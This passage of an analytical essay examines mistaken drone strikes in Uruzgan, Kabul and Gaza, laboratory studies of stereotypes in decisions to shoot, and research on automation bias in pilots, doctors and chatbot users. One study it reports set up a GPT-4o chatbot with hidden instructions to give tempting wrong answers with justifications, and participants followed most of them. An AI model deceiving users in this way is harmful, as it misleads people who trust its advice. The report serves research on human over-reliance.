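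Holder instead thinks the crew and the controller were busy building a legally sufficient case for a strike and had little interest in finding out who the passengers were. The controller's remark at 4:55 and the crew's comment that one truck would make a beautiful target support this explanation. But people who believed they had found the enemy might have said the same things, and the crew were confused when the survivors surrendered at once. The crew and the controller could also have both wanted to attack and misread what they saw. Holder concedes that he cannot generalise with certainty from Uruzgan, which he describes as the only drone operation whose full record is public.

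### Kabul, August 2021

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 also followed a warning. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 Americans during the evacuation, and intelligence reports said the Afghan branch of the Islamic State would attack again with a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. Drone operators found a white Corolla going to a compound they associated with the group and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

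US Central Command, which ran the operation, investigated it within two weeks. In January 2023, after the *New York Times* sued, it released 66 partly redacted pages. They show that analysts interpreted an ordinary working day as matching the warning. When Ahmadi stopped several times to pick up and drop off other men, the analysts called his route erratic and noted that Islamic State cells had driven like that to avoid cameras. Because he was careful when he loaded containers of water into the car, they judged that the cargo was explosives. A motorcycle appeared nearby, as one might on any street in the city. When Ahmadi parked in a courtyard and someone shut the gate, they took the house for a staging post.

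None of these signs was strong, but weak signs can add up, as another invented example shows. Suppose that Kabul has 2,000 white Corollas, that one of them carries a bomb, and that the bomber's car is a hundred times as likely as any other to visit the suspect compound. A Corolla that visits the compound still has only about a 5 per cent chance of being the bomber's. If the analysts then treat the erratic route, the careful loading and the shut gate as three separate signs, each three times as likely from a bomber, they will put the probability at about 57 per cent. But if aid workers do all three just as often as bombers, the probability is still about 5 per cent.

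The analysts also had contrary information. After commanders had approved the strike, a new intelligence report said that the attackers would wait until the following day. The people running the operation went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of the car. One analyst noticed more movement from the house, but too late to react. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that a further review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found several errors, including a failure to notice a child just before the strike. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The youngest child was two, according to the advocacy group CIVIC.

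Said found no violation of law and attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and that a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over the eight hours. Central Command's investigators also named confirmation bias but called the errors unavoidable in the circumstances. That is hard to accept, because the released pages mention no attempt to check the car's number plate or identify the driver, although the redactions may conceal one.

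Said repeatedly warned reporters not to draw wider lessons from what he called a "very unique" strike, carried out in a hurry and under threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions whether the problems were so limited, and the Uruzgan strike gives good reason to agree. In both cases, troops had a general warning of an attack and linked it to particular vehicles on thin evidence, after which everything the passengers did seemed to confirm the link. Hours of watching did not correct the first guess in either case. However, two strikes that went wrong cannot show how often this happens.

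### What overhead video adds and hides

Overhead video lets people watch a place for hours without risking their lives, and it can reveal things no other source would. The analysts in Florida saw a child three hours before the strike. In Mosul, operators twice called off an attack because their video showed civilians. But video can also encourage an attack. In Uruzgan, the controller gave up his plan to fire in front of the vehicles once a better camera raised the prospect of destroying them.

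Infrared cameras work in the dark but do not record colour, so a heat image would not have shown the bright clothes that made the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stop shooting. Drone video often has no sound. Walls and roofs hide people, and Central Command's investigators noted that trees and an overhang had blocked part of the view into Ahmadi's courtyard. Crews also miss what happens before they start watching. The Predator crew began watching the Hazaras after they had set out, so it knew nothing about why they were travelling.

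Even when a person is in full view, it may be hard to tell whether they are a civilian or a combatant. On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators saw figures running into a compound at Gaza's harbour where they expected Hamas fighters. The figures were children, and Israeli missiles killed four boys aged ten and eleven and injured four other children. A naval intelligence officer testified that children run differently from men and that he'd had a feeling these were adults. When Israel's attorney general declined to reopen the case, he accepted that an observer on the ground could easily have seen that they were children, but said that the decision had to be judged legally by the view from the air. The state argued that its forces could not have recognised children in the drone video.

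If that is so, the video could not show whether children were present, which was the most important question, and the absence of visible children in it meant nothing. Seeing no civilians is reassuring only to the extent that the camera would have shown them if they were there. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that children are in a courtyard, and a 40 per cent chance that the camera would show them if they were, seeing none lowers the probability that they are there only to about 38 per cent.

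Live video also tends to distract people from other information. McGuirl, Sarter and Woods simulated decisions under pressure and found that nearly all their participants missed important changes that did not appear in the video but were available from other sources. The late report in Kabul likewise had to compete for attention with live video of the car. The person who decides may also not be watching the video. In Uruzgan, CNA explains, the analysts could not speak directly to the troops on the ground, so the ground commander received the analysts' findings in the Predator crew's words.

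### Fighters who hide among civilians

Soldiers can fairly reply that their enemies exploit the difficulty of telling civilians from combatants. CNA describes opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq who wore no uniform, hid among the population and used human shields. The United Nations has reported that the Taliban recruited children, so the controller's remark about an armed twelve-year-old was not absurd in itself. An observer who assumed any vehicle carrying a child was harmless would eventually be wrong, and the enemy would learn to put children in vehicles.

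The fact that fighters imitate civilians is a good reason to distrust innocent appearances but a poor reason to treat ordinary behaviour as hostile. An act is evidence against someone only if fighters do it more often than civilians do, and imitation narrows that difference. In the road example, if the fighters learn that digging at night attracts missiles and only one in ten still does it, there are 2 fighters among 51 diggers. The probability that a digger is a fighter falls from 17 per cent to 4, while the probability for a man who is not digging rises from 1.1 per cent to 1.9. Both move towards the base rate of 2 per cent, so the crew learns less from watching people dig than it used to.

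Some fighters also want soldiers to mistake civilians for combatants. According to the Department of Defense study, insurgents tried to goad troops into using excessive or indiscriminate force and then exploited the civilian deaths. A unit that responds to concealment by firing on weaker evidence helps such an enemy do this.

The reply's remaining argument is that a soldier who cannot tell fighters from civilians by watching them may still have to act before he learns more. A car bomb outside a crowded airport could kill far more people than a mistaken strike. The analysts in Kabul felt this pressure, and one said the risk of failing to stop an attack weighed heavily. But how much it should weigh depends on how dangerous it would be to wait. In Uruzgan, the vehicles had been driving away from the troops for almost three hours. In Kabul, according to the last intelligence report before the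 strike, the attack would not happen until the next day.

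## Do experiments show that stereotypes change decisions to shoot?

In most experiments that show different people holding the same object, participants shoot sooner or on less evidence when the person belongs to a group they associate with danger. There is weaker evidence that they also shoot more unarmed members of that group, which is the error closest to misidentification. These experiments test the effect of a person's appearance directly, whereas an investigation of a mistaken strike cannot determine what the crew would have done if the people on the screen had looked different.

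### Two laboratory tasks

The best-known test is the first-person shooter task, which Correll, Park and colleagues introduced in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). A player looks at empty scenes, such as a park or a station, until a man appears holding a gun or something harmless like a wallet or phone. The player presses one button to shoot and another to hold fire. The researchers photographed ten Black and ten White men, each equally often with and without a gun, so a man's race did not predict whether he was armed.

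In the first study, 40 students, nearly all of them White, had 850 milliseconds to respond. They made few errors, but on average they shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds sooner than armed White men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. In the second study, the researchers cut the deadline to 630 milliseconds and paid students by their score. The 39 students they analysed failed to shoot about 7 per cent of the armed Black men and 12 per cent of the armed White men. They shot about 16 per cent of the unarmed Black men and 12 per cent of the unarmed White men.

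The result of the last comparison depends on the researchers' decision to drop six pictures that caused unusually many errors. These included one of an unarmed Black man, whom more than 90 per cent of players shot, and four of unarmed White men. When the researchers put the six pictures back, the difference for unarmed men was no longer statistically significant.

Keith Payne's weapon identification task (2001) shows the face and the object separately. In the standard version, described in *The Weapons Identification Task*, a Black or White face appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a gun or a hand tool for another 200. The participant then says which object it was. According to *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, Payne found that after seeing a Black face, people identified guns faster and, when hurried, mistook more tools for guns.

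Payne also estimated how often people answered from what they had seen, and how often they answered "gun" when they did not. Suppose someone recognises the object in 80 per cent of trials and guesses in the rest. If they guess "gun" 60 per cent of the time after a Black face and 40 per cent after a White one, they will call 12 per cent of tools guns in the first case and 8 per cent in the second. Payne traced the bias to the second estimate, which corresponds to these guesses, and attributed it to an automatic association between Black men and guns.

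### Poor discrimination or a lower threshold?

A player might shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men because he is worse at telling a phone from a gun in a Black man's hand. Or he might tell the objects apart equally well in both cases but need less evidence before he shoots a Black man. Signal detection theory separates these explanations.

The theory assumes that each picture gives the player some impression of threat. Armed men make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from armed and unarmed men overlap. The player shoots whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. If *H* is the share of armed men he shoots and *F* the share of unarmed men he shoots, then

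*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. *d′* measures discrimination, and *c* gives the position of the threshold. At zero the player leans neither way, and below zero he leans towards shooting. Worse discrimination lowers *H* and raises *F*, while a lower threshold raises both.

In the second study, *d′* was 2.48 for Black men and 2.47 for White men, so players told armed men from unarmed men equally well in both groups. But *c* was −0.24 for Black men and 0.03 for White men. If players weighed the two kinds of error the same way for both groups, the difference in *c* means they acted as though being Black roughly doubled the odds that a man was armed.

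A lower *c* has at least three possible causes. Participants may have overestimated the chance that the man was armed, which is the mistake identified with Bayes' rule in the case of the night-time diggers. They may have been less concerned about shooting him wrongly. Or every object may have looked slightly more like a gun in a Black man's hand, which would produce the same scores. The theory cannot distinguish these causes, but a briefing on how often people are armed would address only the first.

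The gap also doesn't show which group the players treated wrongly. The game awards 10 points for shooting an armed man and deducts 40 for sparing him, a difference of 50. It awards 5 for sparing an unarmed man and deducts 20 for shooting him, a difference of 25. By the formula used earlier for the soldier at a checkpoint, a player should therefore shoot whenever the probability of a gun exceeds 25/75, or one third. Given how well these players distinguished armed men from unarmed men, the threshold that earns the most points is about −0.28, close to the one they used for Black men. Judged by points alone, they were too reluctant to shoot White men. Bias in these studies means a difference in how players treated the two groups, which is unjustified here because race did not predict whether a man was armed.

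In a third study, with 45 students, Correll and colleagues found that the size of the bias varied with how strongly the students thought American culture portrays Black people as dangerous, but not with the students' own prejudice. In a fourth, Black and White members of the public were equally biased. A widely known stereotype explains these results better than personal dislike does, but they are correlations. A later experiment provides more direct evidence. According to the review *Priors and prejudice*, the bias was stronger in people whom researchers had led to associate Black faces with danger.

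### Headgear, sex and age

Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008), in *The turban effect*, adapted the shooter task to Muslim dress. They used prison photographs of eight men and eight women, half of them with darker skin, and showed each person both with and without headgear, which was a white turban for the men and a white hijab for the women. Players saw 128 targets on the balconies of an apartment building and had 800 milliseconds to respond to each. The researchers analysed the results of 59 Australian students.

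They measured the threshold on a different scale, where 1 is neutral and lower numbers mean a greater tendency to shoot. The average was 0.872 for people in Muslim headgear and 0.935 for the same people bareheaded. Players were also slightly worse at telling armed people from unarmed ones when the people wore headgear, scoring 1.73 against 1.82. By my calculation, a player with these average scores would shoot about 83 per cent of armed people with or without headgear, but 22 per cent of unarmed people with it and 19 per cent without it.

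Players were also readier to shoot men than women, and they were worse at telling armed from unarmed targets when the target was a man. Their threshold for shooting was lowest for darker-skinned men in turbans. These results are the closest laboratory parallel to the suspicion attached to the label "military-age male", although the players never saw that label.

The experiment's main weakness is that it compared turbans and hijabs only with bare heads, so other headgear, such as a baseball cap, might also have had some effect. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the bias came from a stereotype about Muslims or one about terrorists. Players whom they had put in a good mood showed the strongest bias against Muslim headgear, while angry players were slightly more inclined to shoot at any target. If soldiers respond in the same way, anger after an attack would endanger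 civilians whatever they wore.

Fleming, Bandy and Kimble (2009), in *Decisions to Shoot in a Weapon Identification Task*, tested people closer to the military, 37 male cadets at Norwich University in the United States. After seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing, the cadets recognised guns faster and more accurately but also mistook more tools for guns. The pictures combined ethnicity with dress, so the result does not show which mattered. Schofield, Deckman and colleagues, in *Evidence of ingroup bias on the shooter task in a Saudi sample*, varied both with 37 men living in Saudi Arabia. As their title indicates, they found a bias tied to the participants' own group, so a turban may not look threatening to everyone.

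*Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* describes weapon identification experiments with the faces of younger and older men. The association between Black men and danger held for older men as well as younger ones.

### Does training help?

Police officers make a useful comparison because they practise decisions to shoot. Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, tested 124 officers in Denver, 113 officers from 14 states and 127 Denver civilians. All three groups were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. But only the civilians had a significantly lower threshold for shooting Black men (−0.087) than White men (−0.026). The researchers suggested that training lets officers control the final decision even though the stereotype still slows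 them down.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the overall test of whether the racial gap in thresholds differed between the three groups was not significant (*p* = 0.16). The evidence is stronger that, compared with the civilians, the officers told guns from harmless objects more accurately and were less ready to shoot Black men. Both differences would reduce the number of unarmed people they shot.

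*Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in Germany. The study compared 208 police officers with 237 civilians, using pictures of Arab and White men. Both groups responded faster and with fewer errors to armed Arab men than to armed White men, and the bias was about the same size in each. Neither group's responses to unarmed men differed reliably between Arab and White men. The threshold for deciding to shoot was neutral for Arab men but, here too, cautious for White men.

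Practice at the task may reduce the bias. In a 2005 study by Plant and Peruche, police officers made racially biased errors in the first 80 trials, but the bias was no longer significant in the next 80. They may have learned that race didn't predict who was armed. In Correll's version of the task, at least, players get feedback after every trial. Soldiers seldom get such feedback, and they get none when their unit wrongly records a dead civilian as a fighter.

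More realistic training has had encouraging results. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, tested 24 people before and after a military close-combat course. In each test, they cleared a building in which role players acted as an armed enemy, an aggressive but unarmed person and a passive unarmed person. The participants were less likely to fire on an unarmed person after the course. Between the tests, they fought duels with painful training ammunition and took an average of 69 hits each. Immediately afterwards, they remembered only about 26 hits and thought a 28-minute session had lasted about 15 minutes.

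Without a comparison group, the improvement could have come from taking the same kind of test twice. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* describes an experiment with a comparison group, in which police cadets trained in where to direct their gaze and attention made better decisions in live-fire video scenarios than cadets who received traditional firearms training. Neither study tested whether training weakened a stereotype.

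It is also unclear whether military experience has the same effect as police experience. Fleming and Porter (2021) reported in *Shooter Bias in a Weapon Identification Task* that police officers were faster and made fewer false alarms than military cadets, veterans and civilians. But the source is a conference poster abstract, so it deserves little weight.

### Which effects have held up?

In 2015, the psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of the shooter task. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* quotes their conclusion that people were quicker to shoot armed Black targets, slower to decide not to shoot unarmed ones, and more willing to shoot Black targets in general. However, Mother Jones' *People Are Quicker to Shoot a Black Target Than a White Target* (2015) reports that Mekawi and Bresin found little overall difference in how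 often people shot unarmed Black and White targets. Unarmed Black targets were shot more often in studies from American states with looser gun laws.

This is puzzling, because a lower threshold should lead people to shoot more unarmed targets as well as more armed ones. One possible explanation is that players make too few errors for small differences to show when they have longer to respond. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* explains that the bias tends to appear in errors when players have 630 milliseconds and in response times when they have 850. Averaging the two kinds of study could hide an effect that occurs mainly under time pressure.

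But later work has not supported the finding about unarmed people. *Pulling away from the trigger* describes a study with high statistical power in which participants shot more armed Black men than armed White men, but showed no such difference for unarmed men. The German study found the same pattern for Arab men. Research on police is even less consistent. Stelter and colleagues list some studies that found no racial bias in officers and one in which the bias favoured Black targets.

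Results from the weapon identification task have held up better. *The Weapons Identification Task* estimated how far selective publication had distorted earlier results, then reported a close replication that again found that Black faces affected people's responses. I would therefore rely on the claim that stereotypes affect how people process a possible weapon, but not on any particular figure for how many more unarmed people stereotypes lead them to shoot.

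### From a button press to a military strike

Participants in the experiments have to decide whether an object is a gun. Soldiers sometimes face the same decision, as they did when they mistook the Afghan girls' sickles and the farmer's tool for weapons. The experiments are most relevant to such cases, especially when there is little time. In Kabul, by contrast, analysts watched a man load containers into a car and had to work out what he was doing. In a war, even correctly identifying a gun may not be enough to establish that the person holding it is a legitimate target, since a civilian can own a rifle.

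Hours of surveillance could remove a bias that depends on a deadline of less than a second if the extra time gave the observer a clearer view. In Uruzgan, the crew watched for more than three hours without getting a clear view of a weapon, and the longer they watched, the more ambiguous movements they had to interpret. Experiments with single photographs cannot show how a stereotype affects judgments that build on one another, as the crew's did.

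The error rates do not transfer either. In the standard game half the targets are armed, while the share of combatants in a town may be very small. A student thesis, *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, reports that when fewer targets had guns, players generally shot fewer unarmed people, but the racial gap in how they treated armed ones grew. Players also lose only points for a mistake. Soldiers might take more care because they can kill someone, or less because they might be killed themselves. Holding a weapon may also affect judgment, since a randomised trial, *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, found the effect in its title.

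In the shooter task each person also decides alone. On a team, a second analyst can correct the first, as the analysts in Florida might have done by reporting a child. But if everyone on the team shares the stereotype, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Another difference is that soldiers abroad rarely choose between a local man and a man who looks like themselves. Nearly everyone they watch may share the ethnicity and dress that they associate with danger. If that association lowers their threshold for shooting, it does so for the whole population. They will then shoot more civilians without treating any local group worse than another, so comparing the number of victims by ethnicity would not reveal the effect.

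These experiments mostly vary how people look, whereas the expectations that mattered in Uruzgan and Kabul were about how civilians behave. A few come closer to behaviour. Biggs and colleagues included both aggressive and passive unarmed people. *When the response does not match the threat* reports that an actor's posture and whether he had a weapon both changed how threatening participants rated him. In ambiguous cases, though, those ratings poorly predicted whether they would shoot. But posture is part of what participants see on the screen, and none of the experiments described here changed what they believed civilians normally do. To test that, researchers could show everyone the same film of a man digging at night and tell only half of them that farmers there clear their ditches after dark.

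## Why do people defer to machines, and what does the evidence from aviation, medicine and AI assistants show?

A drone crew's false expectation can come from a stereotype or from a label that software puts on the screen. The main reasons people accept such labels too readily are that checking takes attention they need for something else and that the software has usually been right before. Experiments have found pilots, doctors and chatbot users following wrong advice that they had the means to catch. Some have also found people ignoring good advice.

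### Four proposed causes

Psychologists usually offer four explanations for automation bias. The simplest is that people want to save effort. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of a careful search for information. Another explanation is that people are willing to check, but other tasks take their attention. They may also believe the machine is better at the job than they are. Or they may treat it as a colleague who shares the responsibility, and work less hard, as people sometimes do in groups.

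These explanations lead to different predictions. If people defer because their attention is divided, they should stop when their only task is to watch the machine. If they defer because they overrate the machine's skill, those who over-rely on it should also overestimate its accuracy. If they defer because responsibility is shared, adding a second crew member might make the problem worse, and holding one person accountable should reduce it.

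A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave early support to the prediction about attention. Participants monitored an automated system while also steering and managing fuel, and they often missed its failures, especially if its reliability had stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they were as good at noticing failures as people who did the job by hand.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, built a general account on findings like this. A person's initial readiness to rely on a machine depends on her attitudes, her workload and the machine's record. When other tasks compete for her attention, she checks the underlying information less often or less carefully. The machine is usually right, so nothing goes wrong and she checks even less. When the machine does fail, she either misses a problem it didn't flag (an omission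 error) or follows its wrong advice (a commission error). On this account, complacency and automation bias overlap because both begin when people pay less attention to the raw information.

A person who follows wrong advice may not have opened the contrary evidence, may have opened it and explained it away, or may have looked straight at it without taking it in. A computer record that an analyst opened a file is therefore not proof that he considered its contents.

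### Students and pilots in simulated flight

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that most later work cites. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

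The aid failed to announce six of the events. In Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

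Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The published abstract says that students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The averages imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with an aid that failed more often, it would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

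That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the aid caused were twice as harmful as each error it prevented, the aid would have done more harm than good, even though it worked correctly on 88 of the 100 events. Anyone who judges a targeting system by its overall accuracy also needs to compare the harm from the errors it causes with the harm from those it prevents.

The experiment is also evidence against some of the proposed causes. The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at only about 82 per cent, so an inflated belief in its accuracy can't explain their over-reliance. They also didn't feel that the aid saved them effort. Students with and without the aid rated the task equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard, and those with it were no better at keeping the marker on the target. People's reports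 of their own effort are a rough measure, but the results fit wandering attention better than a deliberate decision to do less work.

Results from professionals are more worrying than those from students, who may not care much about a simulated aircraft. Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator where an automated alert warned of a fire in an engine that was working normally. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

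A pilot might sensibly have shut down an engine that he thought was probably fine, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine and ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board. But when the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues that they expected but the simulator had never shown. A pilot who was knowingly playing safe would have no need for such memories. False memories also make a mistaken strike harder to investigate, because an analyst who honestly recalls seeing a weapon may be recalling what the software led him to expect.

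In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. A simple theory of shared responsibility would have predicted that the crews would do worse. Telling some of the airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

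### The reliability paradox

A better aid makes fewer errors, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. In a hypothetical example, an analyst reviews 1,000 software recommendations a month. His original software gets 100 of them wrong. He distrusts it, checks nearly everything and catches 90 of the errors, so 10 get through. A new version gets only 20 wrong. After some months without obvious problems, he checks very little and catches 4 of the errors, so 16 get through.

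If *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that the user catches, then

uncaught errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

The new version cut the error rate, *e*, to a fifth, but the share of errors that the analyst missed, 1 − *c*, rose eightfold, from 10 per cent to 80. Better software leads to more uncaught errors only if the share missed rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls, which requires a user who was careful at the start. If the analyst had already been missing more than a fifth of the errors, the new version would have reduced the number of uncaught errors even if he had stopped checking completely. Skitka's students were already following about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, so a much more accurate aid would almost certainly have helped them.

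The paradox arises more easily when better software also speeds up the work. If the analyst's office uses the new version to process 5,000 recommendations a month instead of 1,000, 100 of them will again be wrong, and at his new rate of checking he will miss 80.

It can be reasonable to check a machine less as it improves. Suppose the machine's error rate is *e*, a check takes *k* in time and trouble and finds an existing error with probability *d*, and an uncaught error does harm *L*. The check is worth making when *e* × *d* × *L* is greater than *k*. Cutting the error rate to a fifth also cuts the expected benefit of each check to a fifth. But in targeting, the harm falls on a stranger and not on the analyst who does the checking, so an analyst who considers only his own time and trouble will stop checking long before he should.

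Something similar happens when a machine does more of a job, whatever its accuracy. According to NASA training slides, more automation brings greater benefits when the machine works correctly and greater problems when it fails. The person has done less of the work, so she understands less of the situation when she has to take over.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors are also prone to automation bias, even though a doctor reading a scan usually has no second task, such as handling a joystick. This suggests that divided attention isn't the whole explanation. In a 2012 systematic review of 74 studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong advice from a clinical decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If doctors working alone got 30 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 38 wrong with wrong advice.

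In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera questioned the common view that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks competing for their attention. They found it in single tasks too, including diagnosis, and proposed that it depends on how hard the advice is to verify. This helps explain the medical results. A student could check the flight aid by glancing at a gauge, but a radiologist can check a suggested reading only by reading the scan. When checking an answer takes as much work as finding it, the aid saves time only if the doctor skips some of the checking.

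Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The study included only a few radiologists in this group, and the figures do not show how well any group would have done without suggestions.

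In a larger American experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI help, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. The drop was larger than the gain partly because the clinicians were already right in most cases, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

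The same problem has since appeared in medicine with chatbots, whose advice is more persuasive. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received errors in three of the six cases scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those who received only correct advice. The trial had no group without advice, so the gap reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the missing benefit of correct advice. Still, the result shows that physicians with this much training could not reliably tell wrong advice from correct advice.

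Long use of an aid may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had become used to AI assistance detected fewer growths when they worked without it. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

### People who ask a chatbot

Cockpit alerts and diagnostic software perform narrow tasks, and their users get to know them over years. Language models answer almost any question in fluent prose, with an explanation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It also describes the systems' abilities as "jagged", because a system can succeed at a difficult task and fail at one that seems easier. When a human expert answers a hard question correctly, that is good evidence that they can answer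 easier ones. The same inference is less reliable for an AI system, so it is hard to know when to rely on one.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested what people do when an AI assistant is wrong. Participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

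The first experiment was conducted in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom had access to the chatbot. This group consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the damage. Many of those people would have given the tempting answer anyway, since participants without the chatbot got only 46 per cent of the questions right. People also chose when to consult it, perhaps mostly when they were stuck. Accuracy over all the questions, whether or not people asked for help, is the better measure because the researchers randomised whether the chatbot would be right. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the chatbot was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with having no chatbot.

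Those two results average 51 per cent, slightly better than people did alone. The questions are harder than they look, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped a little, and people were not foolish simply to follow it. The effect on confidence is a clearer sign of trouble. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

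Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined task, such as a sum, and remains in charge of the reasoning. The distinction is useful, but the experiments do not measure it well. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that a participant followed as surrender, although some participants may have worked through the chatbot's justification, found it convincing and still missed the error.

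The differences between people who surrendered to the chatbot and those who didn't fit the idea that people defer because they believe the machine is more skilled, and fit it better than Skitka's results do. People who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. These are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the differences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) urges similar caution about a study of people who credit an AI with knowledge or intelligence. Those people may also rely on it more, but that does not establish that one causes the other.

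In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit reduced regular chatbot users' accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong from 20 per cent to 12. People did not follow wrong answers more often under the limit (72 per cent, against 75 without it). Regular users could still doubt the chatbot, but had less time to find the right answer themselves. In the third experiment, small payments and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but they still accepted more than half.

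### People who ignore good advice

Other researchers have found that people rely on AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI that estimated the probability. The estimates were calibrated, so statements rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true about 90 per cent of the time. When the AI was confident, participants would have scored higher by adopting its answer. They gave too much weight to their own impressions, and this overconfidence explained nearly all of the shortfall. In earlier work on medical diagnosis, by contrast, Agarwal and others had traced such a shortfall to too little confidence in the AI.

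The participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory of automation bias predicts, but this had little effect on their accuracy. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those cases added almost nothing.

These results look like the opposite of Shaw and Nave's, but the same behaviour could produce both. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 true-or-false questions and someone accepts its answer 85 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. He accepts 8 or 9 of its 10 wrong answers, which looks like automation bias, and rejects 13 or 14 of its 90 right ones, which looks like algorithm aversion. He scores 78, when he could have scored 90 by always agreeing. Telling him to trust the AI less would lead him to reject a few more wrong answers, but even more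 right ones. He would do better if he could tell which answers to doubt. Shaw and Nave's participants could do this only slightly, since they followed the AI 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent when it was wrong.

The fact-checking experiment is good evidence that people can rely too little on an accurate AI whose probabilities are well calibrated. It is weaker evidence about targeting, where nobody may know whether identifications scored at 90 per cent are correct 90 per cent of the time, and where shooting a civilian and sparing a fighter are not equally bad mistakes.

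### When to expect each error

Omission errors are most likely when people have other work to do and rely on the aid to alert them to problems. In Skitka and colleagues' study of crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, possibly because people who know about the bias can check the advice they get, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid stays silent.

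Commission errors become more likely when advice is hard to verify and when the person might have reached the same wrong answer alone. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the answers that intuition suggests. Bizarre mistakes would be easier to catch than plausible ones, such as labelling a man digging at night as a bomber.

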